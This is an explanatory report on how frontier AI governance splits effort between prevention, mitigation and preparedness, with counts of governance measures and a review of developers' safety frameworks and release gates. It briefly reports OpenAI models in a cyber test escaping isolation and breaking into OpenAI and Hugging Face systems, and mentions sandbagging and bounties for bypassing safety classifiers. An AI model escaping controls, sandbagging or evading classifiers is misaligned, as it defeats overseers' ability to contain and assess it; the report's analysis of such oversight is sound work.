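# How frontier AI governance divides its effort between prevention, mitigation and preparedness

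## What prevention, mitigation and preparedness cover

Frontier AI governance consists of the rules, institutions and working practices that companies, governments and others use to try to limit the harm that frontier AI can do. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems that people build on them. The same general-purpose model may write software, explain a laboratory procedure and plan a holiday, which is a large part of why it is hard to govern. A model that is at the frontier one year may not be there the next. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, used the term in 2023 for models that would exceed any that existed then.

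Developers do much of the governing themselves. They test their models and decide when to release them, and several publish a frontier safety framework, a policy stating which capabilities or behaviours trigger which safeguards. Governments pass laws and bring lawsuits, and some run AI security institutes, public bodies whose technical staff test models and study their risks. Auditors and outside evaluators check whether developers do what they claim.

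In November 2026, several of these applied to OpenAI at the same time. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would examine its models and safeguards from the inside. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California had just sued the company. OpenAI tied the assessments to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, an agreement between the US government and large technology firms.

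Funders are less visible. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) lists one example among its references, the Societal Resilience Fund that Microsoft and OpenAI launched in 2024. Some of the people who most affect the outcome would not think of themselves as governing AI. A hospital, for example, has no say in how a developer trains its models, but the state of the hospital's backups may determine how much damage an AI-assisted attack on it does.

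The effort of all these bodies includes binding rules, staff time, money, research, and the attention of politicians and senior managers. There is no standard way to convert one into another. A disclosure law may require little work from a legislature and a great deal from a company, and nobody has put a monetary value on a week of a minister's attention. Anyone who claims that most of the effort goes to one kind of measure therefore has to specify which form of effort they mean.

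### A rule for sorting measures

Prevention, mitigation and preparedness differ in how they relate to a harmful event, in which an AI system acts harmfully or someone uses it to do harm. Prevention aims to stop the event from occurring. Mitigation reduces the damage if it does occur. Preparedness covers the plans, duties, skills and channels that people set up in advance so that they can respond to an event and learn from it.

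A measure's category depends on when it takes effect, which may be long after the work was done. For example, a hospital may copy its records every night for years before an attack. The copies do nothing to keep an attacker out and become valuable only once he has locked the originals, so backups are mitigation. A rehearsed plan for restoring the records is preparedness, because it gives people the means to act and does nothing until they use it. The line between mitigation and preparedness is less sharp than the line between either of them and prevention. It also matters less, because critics of AI governance usually contrast prevention with the other two together.

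Sorted this way, some common measures come out as follows.

| Measure | What it does | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests tied to a release decision | Keep a dangerous model from the public until safeguards are ready | Prevention |
| Training a model to refuse harmful requests | Denies the user help before he can act on it | Prevention |
| Identity checks on users | Turn away people likely to do harm | Prevention, with a by-product for investigators |
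| Screening of orders for synthetic DNA | Stops a would-be attacker from obtaining material | Prevention |
| Monitoring of use | Blocks a harmful act, or cuts one short | Prevention or mitigation |
| Software patching | Closes a flaw before an attack, or during one | Prevention or mitigation |
| Shutting down a system that is already doing harm | Ends the event early | Mitigation |
| Backups of essential data | Shorten the disruption after an attack | Mitigation |
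| Incident reporting | Tells others what happened, so that they can respond and learn | Preparedness |
| Emergency plans and tabletop exercises | Settle in advance who does what | Preparedness |

The test in the first row counts as prevention only because of the decision that depends on it. If the same results went to a health ministry planning for an outbreak, they would serve preparedness.

Monitoring is the hardest case to classify. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's frontier safety framework, says that monitoring of users should stop or catch malicious ones "before they have achieved an unacceptable scale of harm", which allows for some harm. Monitoring is prevention when it blocks an answer before it reaches the user, and mitigation when it flags an account after a week of attacks. The same software and staff may do both. An accurate count would either split monitoring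 between prevention and mitigation or classify it by what usually happens after an alert.

Patching can also be either prevention or mitigation, depending on when it happens. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a 2026 policy paper, recommends that defenders find and fix software weaknesses before powerful means of attack become widely available. This is prevention, even when the people installing the patch work for a bank or a water company and have no contact with AI developers. Patching becomes mitigation once an attack is spreading between victims, because it then limits how far the attack gets.

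Identity checks mainly serve to prevent misuse. OpenAI's framework lists "trust-based access" among its safeguards, which is meant to limit the model to people who won't misuse it in the ways the company fears. Records from these checks may also help investigators trace someone who slipped through. That use counts as preparedness, but few developers would run the checks for that reason alone.

The duty to report incidents and the channels for doing so count as preparedness, because a report cannot stop the event it describes but helps people respond to it and learn from it. A report may well stop the next event, but if that made reporting a form of prevention, every lesson from a disaster would be prevention too, and the distinction would be useless. Reporting is therefore classified by its effect on the event reported, not on later ones. Reports of near misses, events that could have become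 incidents but did not, also count as preparedness because they use the same channels and help people learn in the same way.

Whether a measure counts as prevention or mitigation can depend on which event is treated as the harmful one. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models were running in internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards. According to the same OpenAI policy paper, they got round the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of the company's own research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models. If the harmful event is the intrusion at Hugging Face, then Hugging Face's own defences were a form of prevention, and they failed. If it is the earlier break-in at OpenAI, the same defences count as mitigation, since they could only limit an event already under way. Neither choice is wrong, but a count that switches between them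 from one measure to the next can be made to support almost any conclusion. Treating the first harmful act, wherever it happens, as the event for every measure causes the fewest problems.

### The phases of emergency management

The three terms come from emergency management, which is commonly divided into five phases: prevention, mitigation, preparedness, response and recovery (City of St. Louis, *Steps of Emergency Management*). The City of Irvine, California, describes response as action taken during or immediately after a disaster to protect life and property, and recovery as the long work of restoring the community.

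Response and recovery do not need a separate category when sorting AI measures. Carrying them out is mitigation, because both reduce the damage from an event that has already happened. The training, contracts and spare equipment that make them possible are preparedness. In a year without a serious event, nearly everything a government spends on "response" therefore pays for preparedness.

Emergency managers also disagree about the boundaries between these categories, for example in how they classify levees. The *Prevention* entry in the glossary of the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) gives embankments that eliminate flood risk as an example of prevention. St. Louis classifies levees as mitigation, which it uses to include making an emergency less likely. Irvine combines prevention and mitigation into one phase, so it doesn't have to choose between them.

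The meaning of preparedness also varies between sources. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) lists protection instead of preparedness among its five key areas, and treats preparedness as a continuous cycle of planning, training and exercising. The 2007 edition of NFPA 1600, a US standard whose definitions the University of Akron reproduces, defines preparedness to include advance work that supports prevention. A course for safety inspectors would be preparedness under that definition but prevention under the rule above, because the inspectors' job is to stop the event.

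The United Nations' vocabulary is the closest match to the rule. UNDRR's *Mitigation* (2017) defines the word as lessening or minimising the adverse impacts of a hazardous event. UNDRR's *Preparedness* covers the knowledge and capacities that let people anticipate, respond to and recover from disasters, with contingency planning and stockpiles as examples. An older United Nations wording, which the Asian Disaster Reduction Center (ADRC) reproduces, distinguishes measures "to avoid (prevention) or to limit (mitigation and preparedness)". The one difference from the rule is that UNDRR also counts work during or after a disaster as prevention when it prevents a secondary hazard, such as contaminated water. The rule holds the first event fixed, so it classes that work as mitigation.

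### Names that mislead

Titles can be a very misleading guide to how AI governance divides its effort. The clearest case is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which by the rule is mostly prevention, because it restricts development and deployment before anything has gone wrong. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI tests new frontier models for dangerous capabilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research itself. If a model reaches the "High" threshold, OpenAI may not deploy it until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. At the "Critical" threshold, safeguards are also required during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that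 would be good enough.

Two of the risk-specific safeguards listed in OpenAI's framework extend beyond the company. Under one, OpenAI contributes to public policy and pandemic preparedness, and under the other, to policies and tools for cyberdefence. The framework sets no amount or deadline for either contribution.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes its purpose as preparing for frontier *capabilities* that create new risks of severe harm. Preparedness here means the company's readiness for what its next model can do, not a society's readiness for an attack. The usage goes back to 2023, when OpenAI set up a team called Preparedness to bring together capability assessment, evaluations and red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The team's first public competition used both "preparedness" and "prevention" in its title, "AI Preparedness Challenge for catastrophic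 misuse prevention".

The way the framework selects risks also helps explain its emphasis, since it largely commits OpenAI to acting before harm occurs. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely only if it meets five criteria, and the last is that the harm would be instantaneous or irremediable, meaning that people would feel it at once or no feasible measure could remedy it.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that a new version of the framework was coming. The old thresholds were still in use on 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra the company's first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity.

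The term "mitigation" has the opposite problem of covering too much. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George et al., 2025), a taxonomy from the MIT FutureTech group, follows the Society for Risk Analysis in defining a mitigation as an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk. Reducing likelihood is prevention, so prevention, mitigation and preparedness all fall under the one word. The 831 mitigations in the group's database include board structures and whistleblower protection as well as incident response.

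The taxonomy's categories also do not separate prevention, mitigation and preparedness. "Operational Process" includes testing and access management, which act before an event, and incident response and recovery, which act after one. It includes "post-deployment monitoring" too, but much of what a developer does after releasing a model is still meant to prevent harm, since deployment is not the harmful event. In climate policy, as UNDRR warns in its glossary, "mitigation" has a different meaning: cutting the greenhouse gas emissions that cause the problem. Someone who comes to AI from climate work may therefore take "mitigation" to mean prevention.

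"Resilience" is a society's capacity to withstand, adapt to and recover from harm, which mitigation and preparedness together build. Much of the work outside the developer now uses the term, including the adaptation framework of Bernardi and colleagues. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines societal resilience as the ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks and harms. Its examples include incident response protocols for cyberattacks, which fit the first definition, and the screening of DNA orders, which is prevention under the rule used here. "Resist", which is also the first verb in the United Nations definition in PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk*, can mean either withstanding a shock or preventing it. A budget line marked "resilience" may therefore include a fair amount of prevention, and readers cannot tell how much from the label.

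### The claim, and the decision behind it

The claim is that work on governing frontier AI concentrates on prevention and gives much less attention to mitigation and preparedness. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, applies it to developers' published policies and the capacity to coordinate when prevention fails. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) holds that discourse on AI safety has concentrated "almost entirely on prevention and alignment", where alignment is the attempt to make a system pursue what its designers intend. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes a milder claim. It expects frontier AI to cause some incidents even with safeguards in place, and it notes gaps in putting incident response into practice.

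These claims concern separate things: what companies write in their policies, what researchers discuss, and what governments fund. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that early funding and data collection for resilience have increased since January 2025. This is compatible with everything in the previous paragraph, because funding can grow from a very low base without changing the debate.

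The division can also be lopsided without being wrong. If an event is easy to prevent and impossible to repair, most of the effort should come before it. But neglecting early action does serious harm if some events can't be prevented and that action would halve the damage.

Governments and developers usually have to divide their effort between prevention, mitigation and preparedness within a fixed budget. A ministry that can hire twenty specialists must decide how many will test models and how many will write and rehearse emergency plans. A developer must decide whether its next security engineer will harden the test environment or build a way to shut down a model that has escaped from it. Both can start from the existing totals, but they also need to know how much harm the next hire would avert in each post.

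## Counting where governance effort goes

Nobody appears to have published a figure for how existing governance work divides between prevention, mitigation and preparedness. The available evidence consists of a confident judgement that prevention dominates, several counts that researchers made for other purposes, and some very large sums of money that are not broken down by kind. The most useful count covers 831 measures, which anyone can re-sort by when each one takes effect. Prevention then comes out well ahead, although the size of its lead depends heavily on one or two decisions about how to classify measures.

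### How to make the count

Anyone measuring how governance effort is divided must choose a unit to count, draw a sample, code each item, check that a second coder reaches the same answers, and report the items that fit no category.

The result depends heavily on whether one counts measures or documents. For each subcategory in their database of the 831 measures, Saeri and colleagues report how many measures it contains and how many of their 13 source documents mention it. Testing and auditing has 127 measures and incident reporting has 30, yet 12 documents mention the first and 11 mention the second. Nearly every document covers incident reporting, but the documents list far more separate measures for testing.

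A count of measures gives more weight to detailed documents. A document that splits testing into ten types adds ten measures, while one that only requires thorough testing adds one. A count of documents ignores detail, so a sentence on incident reporting counts as much as a chapter. Both methods count a legal duty the same as a suggestion.

Money is easier to add up, but a government's budget omits the costs that its laws impose on companies, and gifts in kind are counted at whatever price the giver assigns. Staff numbers avoid the pricing problem but omit contractors and computing power, and job titles don't reliably show what people do. An engineer who monitors use may do both prevention and mitigation in one day, and only time records would show the split.

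The choice of documents can determine the result before anyone codes them. A sample of advice to AI developers will not include hospitals' backups, however much hospitals spend on them. A sample meant to represent all of frontier AI governance also needs documents from hospitals, banks, water companies and emergency services. Without them, the result describes only developers and should be reported that way.

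Coders need a written rule for classifying measures, and they need to agree in advance on the harmful event that the categories refer to. They should code each measure by its text rather than its title, because titles in this field are often misleading.

Two coders will agree on some items by luck. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

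Kappa's correction for chance agreement matters when one category is very large. Suppose that two coders each put 70% of items under prevention, 20% under mitigation and 10% under preparedness. If they assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would still agree on 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 54% of items. An observed agreement of 80% would therefore give a kappa of only (0.80 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.57, which researchers usually call moderate.

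Some items will fit no category, or fit all of them. The honest approach is to list them separately and report the shares both with and without them. Forcing every item into a category makes the table tidier, but how those items are assigned may determine the result.

### A judgement from the literature

Mengesha did not use a procedure of this sort, and did not claim to. He describes existing governance efforts as "heavily concentrated on prevention", and points to substantial work on alignment and testing, limits on use, compliance audits and regulatory norms. He considers mitigation and preparedness far less developed. He writes that monitoring and incident reporting have begun to attract attention, but that there are few proposals on coordination and crisis management, which makes the capacity to coordinate the least explored part of the field.

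The accompanying figure is a diagram without quantities, showing the risk of harm building up downstream and the opportunities for prevention upstream. Mengesha read the literature and summarised his impression of it, without drawing a sample or coding the works. The passage cites five works for the various kinds of prevention and one for monitoring and reporting. That five-to-one ratio does not measure relative effort, since one of the five works is the European Union's entire AI Act.

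His terms also describe ideas more than practice. Officials may quietly rehearse for crises even when few papers cover crisis coordination, and many papers may discuss audits that nobody carries out.

Mengesha could still be right. He is well read, so his impression of the field is evidence about it. His references include recent work on emergency response to loss of control, so he has not simply overlooked work outside prevention. His proposal for a registry of response plans assumes only that coordination is weak, which could be true at almost any ratio of prevention to other work. But a funder cannot tell from his paper whether prevention gets 60% of the effort or 95%.

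### Re-sorting 831 measures

Saeri and colleagues come much closer to a real count. They gathered 13 documents from 2023 to 2025 that proposed structured lists of AI risk mitigations, a term they use broadly to include prevention. They chose the documents by hand, starting from ones they knew, following up the references and searching for work by prominent authors and organisations. They left out non-English documents and sector-specific measures.

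Two documents account for 45% of the measures in the database. A profile of generative AI risks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology supplied 203, and a UK government paper on emerging safety processes supplied 170. A Californian bill, the only proposed law from a legislature to have its own entry, supplied 10.

Saeri and colleagues had planned to rely on language models for the extraction and coding. They explain in the July 2025 version of their scan that the models missed some measures, merged others and occasionally produced ones that no document contained. Team members then checked the documents by hand. For the coding, a model proposed a category with a justification, a team member accepted or changed it, and others cross-checked the result. The team published no agreement score. Reviewers who had already seen the model's answer were not quite independent second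 coders, so some of the consistency may come from the model.

The 23 subcategories follow the life of an AI system and the organisation around it. Sorting them by kind takes some judgement, and here is one defensible way.

| Kind | Subcategories, with number of measures | Total | Share of all | Share of those sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Testing and auditing (127), data governance (57), model safety engineering (38), model and infrastructure security (32), safety decision frameworks (31), access management (23), content safety controls (22), model alignment (9), staged deployment (8) | 347 | 42% | 73% |
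| Mitigation | Post-deployment monitoring (50), incident response and recovery (30), user rights and recourse (19) | 99 | 12% | 21% |
| Preparedness | Incident reporting (30) | 30 | 4% | 6% |
| Cross-cutting or unclassed | Risk management (125), risk disclosure (44), system documentation (37), board structure and oversight (35), societal impact assessment (28), governance disclosure (24), third-party access (19), items outside the taxonomy (16), environmental impact (11), whistleblower protection (10), conflicts of interest (8) | 357 | 43% | – |

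The total is 833 because it uses the sum of the transparency subcategories, 173, instead of the 171 that Saeri and colleagues state for that category. The difference is too small to matter.

The last row contains more measures than prevention does. Most are arrangements that could support any kind of work, such as a board committee or a model's documentation. Saeri and colleagues could not place sixteen of the measures in this row in their own scheme, including a safety-first culture, testimony to policymakers and a recommendation to avoid hype.

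Risk management is the item most worth debating, because its 125 measures outnumber everything under mitigation. Saeri and colleagues admit that the label covers many different activities. Their examples include checks on whether a developer's safety framework is adequate, a method for analysing how a system's controls could fail, and updated due diligence for organisations that buy generative AI. These are all ways to find problems before they happen, so by the timing rule they lean towards prevention. A critic could argue that the whole group belongs under preparedness because some risk registers also contain contingency plans.

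Other moves are possible too. Monitoring could go under prevention, and some of the 127 testing and auditing measures may have no release decision attached, which would make them cross-cutting. The effects on the shares are large:

| Coding | Prevention | Mitigation | Preparedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the first table | 73% | 21% | 6% |
| Risk management moves to prevention | 79% | 16% | 5% |
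| Risk management moves to preparedness | 58% | 16% | 26% |
| Monitoring moves to prevention | 83% | 10% | 6% |
| Testing and auditing move to cross-cutting | 63% | 28% | 9% |
| Testing and auditing move to cross-cutting, and risk management to preparedness | 46% | 21% | 33% |

These percentages are shares of the measures coded as prevention, mitigation or preparedness. Prevention has a majority in every row except the last, which combines two decisions that both lower its share. The second decision is hard to defend given what the risk-management measures contain. A prevention share of roughly 60% to 85% seems reasonable for these 13 documents.

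The boundary between mitigation and preparedness is much less clear. Saeri and colleagues put emergency shutdown procedures, response plans and safety drills under incident response, but by the timing rule plans and drills are preparedness. If all 30 incident response measures were reclassified as preparedness, mitigation would fall to 69 and preparedness would double to 60, with prevention unchanged at 73%. The 6% share for preparedness is therefore an artefact of the subcategories, and the combined 27% for mitigation and preparedness is safer to quote. Coding the individual measures would be better still, and is possible because the database is public.

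A deeper problem with the sample is that, as Saeri and colleagues note, the documents mostly address organisations that develop or deploy the most capable systems, with less attention to regulators, purchasers, users and affected communities. Developers control training, testing and release, so a list of actions for them will lean towards prevention even if society as a whole divides its effort evenly. The 73% figure fairly describes the advice that frontier developers receive but provides little information about hospitals or emergency planners.

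### Counts of laws and policies

The MIT AI Risk Initiative, the wider project that includes the scan, has also mapped a far larger set of texts from AGORA, an archive of AI-related laws, regulations, standards and other governance documents. The Emerging Technology Observatory maintains the archive at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In a pilot, CSET and MIT researchers compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had it classify more than 950 documents. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) extended the work to over 1,000 documents, and the current results use the Initiative's snapshot of the archive from 23 March 2026.

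The researchers coded this large corpus by the risks, sectors, actors and stages of an AI system's life that each document covers. The MIT AI Risk Initiative lists security vulnerabilities, governance failure, lack of robustness, loss of privacy and lack of transparency as the risks with the widest coverage. AI welfare and risks from several AI systems acting together are among those with the least. These categories can't be converted into prevention, mitigation and preparedness, because a document on security vulnerabilities may require developers to fix them, require victims to report attacks, or fund recovery afterwards.

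The finding about stages looks more promising, and at first it seems to contradict Mengesha. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Lifecycle Stages* reports that governance documents mention risks most often in relation to deployment, operation and monitoring, and least often in relation to data collection. The Initiative calls this a "post-hoc framing" and concludes that current governance favours downstream controls over early intervention.

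The disagreement is mostly about where to divide the timeline. MIT's stages run from planning a system to operating it, so anything at release or later counts as downstream. The timing rule divides at the harmful event, which may happen months after release or never. A law that makes a bank test a system before switching it on belongs to the deployment stage but is still prevention, so both claims could be true of the same thousand documents.

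MIT acknowledges weaknesses in the mapping. Most of the documents are proposals from the US government, mainly federal and in English, so bills that never became law strongly influence the results. The model tends to classify a document as covering a risk whenever governance language appears nearby. It also misapplied the "governance failure" category so badly that, according to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, the category's high rank cannot support any conclusion. The model was tested on only six documents, a small sample for classifying a thousand, and a fuller validation study is still under way.

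Counting only enacted laws avoids the problem of bills that never passed. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* examined 147 AI-related laws that the US Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025, and sorted them by what they do. Most commission studies, assess impacts, fund AI-related activities, bring people together or call for further governance documents. Few set performance requirements or create new institutions.

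The Observatory also found about twice as many laws that address risks as laws that address harms. It defines a "risk" as a property of a system, such as bias or unreliability, and a "harm" as a consequence in the world, such as damage to infrastructure. The ratio therefore doesn't compare prevention with mitigation, since a law to prevent damage to the electricity grid would count under harms.

Many of the 147 laws also have little to do with frontier AI. Most come from annual defence acts. One of the Observatory's examples requires the US Coast Guard to assess unmanned vessels and satellite tracking, and another allows grants for teaching AI, among other subjects, to teenagers in a military training programme. Under the timing rule, most of these laws would go in the cross-cutting row or drop out of the sample.

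Another approach is to score how thoroughly each document deals with each risk. In a post on an online forum, one analyst did this for 21 prominent documents, including laws, company policies and international declarations, and 29 kinds of risk. A score of 0 meant no mention, 1 a mention without an operative provision, 2 specific provisions, and 3 provisions with enforcement. The mean across all 609 combinations was 0.64, and crisis coordination scored close to zero everywhere.

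That last result fits Mengesha's view that coordination is the least developed area. But ten other topics also scored near zero, including monitoring for models that only pretend to be aligned, which belongs largely to prevention. One analyst chose the 21 instruments and scored them all, with no second coder. Taking the mean assumes that the step from no mention to a mention is equal to the step from a provision to an enforced one, which is hard to believe. It also gives a company's voluntary policy the same weight as the AI Act. The analyst published the excerpts and reasoning behind each score, so others can redo the exercise.

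### From mentions to money and staff

All these counts measure text, which is a weak proxy for effort. In Saeri and colleagues' table, for example, model alignment accounts for 9 of the 831 measures and appears in only 5 of the 13 documents. Yet *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* criticizes the field for focusing its discussion almost entirely on prevention and alignment. It would be odd to conclude from the table that hardly anyone works on alignment, since a framework can mention alignment research in one line without describing it.

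The number of mentions is also a poor guide to effect. One sentence requiring a developer to be able to shut down its model could prevent or limit more damage than thirty sentences on documentation, or it could do nothing because nobody enforces it. Saeri and colleagues warn that frequency reflects neither importance nor adoption, and they do not assess the cost or effectiveness of the measures in their taxonomy.

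Money would be a more direct measure of effort, but it is hard to sort into prevention, mitigation and preparedness. The largest recent sums, which come from OpenAI and the nonprofit that controls it, are an example.

In September 2026 OpenAI committed $1 billion to cyberdefence. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026), the company will offer AI tools, training and technical help to operators of essential services, first in the United States and later elsewhere. All of this effort is outside the developer, where critics want more of it. But the split between prevention and mitigation depends on how operators use the tools. A water company could use them to patch flaws, which is prevention, or to contain an intruder, which is mitigation, and OpenAI may not know the proportions.

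The pledge may also cost OpenAI considerably less than $1 billion. The News International's *OpenAI pledges $1 billion for cyberdefense as AI safety scrutiny mounts* (2026) describes it as subsidised access to OpenAI's own tools, and the company sets their price. A billion dollars in cash for hospitals to spend on spare equipment would be a different kind of commitment, but a table of pledges would list the same amount for both.

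The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation separately promised in March 2026 to grant at least $1 billion over the following year. OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* lists the areas covered as life sciences, jobs and economic impact, AI resilience and programmes still to come. The foundation had earlier pledged $25 billion to health and AI resilience, but WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) notes that it set no time frame. The earlier pledge therefore provides no annual figure for comparison.

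Much of this money is unrelated to governing AI. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* mentions the foundation's first $100 million of life-science grants, which aim to help prevent and treat diseases such as Alzheimer's. The foundation gave another $40.5 million to 208 community organisations in December 2025, then $9.5 million in a second round, and has promised a further $50 million for 2026. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) does not break down the billion by health, jobs and resilience.

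A figure for AI resilience alone would not show how effort divides between prevention, mitigation and preparedness either. OpenAI describes the programme as including biosecurity, where it wants to improve "detection, prevention, and mitigation", and the safety of AI models, where it wants to fund independent testing, stronger standards and basic research. By the timing rule, the model-safety work is mostly prevention, and the biosecurity work could be any of the three. The programme also covers tools for younger users. OpenAI the company uses "resilience" just as broadly. Its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced grants to 14 independent projects on "economic opportunity and societal resilience", a category that could include both retraining schemes and emergency plans.

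Older spending is easier to sort because there was little of it. The nonprofit granted about $7.6 million in 2024. Observer highlights two grants that made up about a quarter of that total. One gave $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for research on aligning AI systems more capable than people, which is prevention. The other gave $1 million to an AI safety fund that has since disbanded. The 2026 pledges are more than a hundred times larger than all of the nonprofit's 2024 grants, so any total that includes them will depend almost entirely on how someone classifies those two announcements.

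Tax filings are unlikely to show where governance effort goes. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told WTOP News that the forms are poorly suited to capturing OpenAI's activities or how far those activities serve its charitable mission. Like most government accounts, the forms also were not designed to separate prevention from preparedness.

AI security institutes raise the same difficulty. Even a budget broken down by team would not show what each team's work is for, because one evaluator's results may inform both a release decision and a health ministry's outbreak plan. There appears to be no public count of staff, at institutes or at developers, that separates prevention, mitigation and preparedness.

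No published figure for money or staff can be divided between prevention, mitigation and preparedness, so there is no financial evidence for or against Mengesha's claim. The missing data would not be especially hard to collect. A funder could ask each applicant which harmful event the project concerns and whether the work would take effect before, during or after it. Projects could divide their budgets between answers. The ministry could ask its twenty specialists the same questions and have them record their hours by answer.

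## Testing models and deciding on release

A test prevents harm only if a decision depends on its result. A deployment gate creates such a decision through a rule that a developer may not release a model, or train it further, until stated conditions are met. Most gates are in developers' own frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework in September 2023, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since published their own.

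### From a threat to a decision

A developer first names a threat, for example a small group that uses a model to help make a biological weapon. It then sets a threshold, usually a level of capability at which the threat would become serious without further safeguards. Staff or outside testers examine the model, compare the results with the threshold, and pass them to whoever decides whether to release, restrict or withhold the model. In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) describe similar steps, along with the internal rules meant to keep a company to its own framework. They also point out that no universal standard exists for acceptable risk, so each developer chooses its own.

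A capability test measures what a model can do when testers try hard to get it to perform. An alignment test measures what the model tends to do, such as whether it deceives its users or goes beyond its assigned task. Developers also test their safeguards, because a dangerous capability matters less if users can't access it.

Capability tests tend to underestimate models, since testers may fail to draw out everything a model can do. In a 2024 review on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or take the best of several attempts. The company thought the risk of a large underestimate was low and began to track such gaps systematically.

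Anthropic tests its safeguards, for example, by paying outsiders who find ways around the classifiers it uses to block help with biological weapons. It also set itself the goal of developing an internal method at least as good as all those outsiders together. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that Anthropic judged this goal met in October 2026, after comparing an automated attack system with bounty programmes run between April and September.

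In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, Pistillo (2025) reviews complaints that many thresholds are too vague to trigger action reliably, because reasonable people could disagree about whether a model offers "meaningfully improved assistance" with a weapon. He proposes replacing them with a standard list of smaller skills that a model must have before it can do the dangerous task. These skills would be easier to test for and would give some warning.

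Even a numerical threshold can be misread. In February 2026 Anthropic set one at a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, a much lower bar than doubling the rate of progress, and Anthropic clarified it in April. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), includes an example. Suppose that in an ordinary year computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined factor of 9. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for a factor of 9 × 9 = 81.

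### What the frameworks require

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in effect since 8 July 2026, has four thresholds. For each, Anthropic lists the measures it plans to take regardless of what its competitors do.

| Threshold | What a model could do | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use one | Keep at least the current classifiers, access controls and security |
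| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Stand in for scarce specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on early detection and response |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | Publish the models' capabilities, tendencies and monitoring |
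| Automated research | Replace Anthropic's researchers and engineers at competitive cost, or double the rate of AI progress | Research stronger security, log and analyse internal development, and assess alignment systematically |

Anthropic recommends that all developers make a strong argument at each threshold that the danger is contained, but it does not commit to doing so alone. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. If they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models are already as dangerous, the board and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must also approve.

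None of the four thresholds concerns cyberattacks. Williams and Freund note that references to cyber operations disappeared in February, although cyber operations had only ever been a capability under assessment. OpenAI does have a cyber threshold, and its Astra model reached the highest level in September. The same model could therefore face a cyber threshold at OpenAI and no equivalent at the other company.

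OpenAI's Preparedness Framework bars it from deploying models at the High threshold without sufficient safeguards, but makes an exception for competition. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a model that posed a critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above medium risk. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the framework barely specifies how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, and that OpenAI had not yet decided how to respond to Critical capabilities.

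Some of the hardest risks to handle had no complete test for deciding on release. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, among the areas where the company was still developing threat models and tests. A model that sandbagged well could pass the tests for every other threat by hiding its capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) attributed OpenAI's decision to rewrite the framework, most of which dated from 2023, to models that were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds.

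Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Pistillo groups it with the early Anthropic and OpenAI frameworks, which all made the same basic promise to add safeguards if a model reached a threshold, and to stop scaling and deployment if those safeguards appeared insufficient.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic withdrew the strongest version of that promise on 24 February 2026. It had described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. This implied that it would pause if the measures were not ready.

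Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argued that if Anthropic paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund report a further reason, which is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

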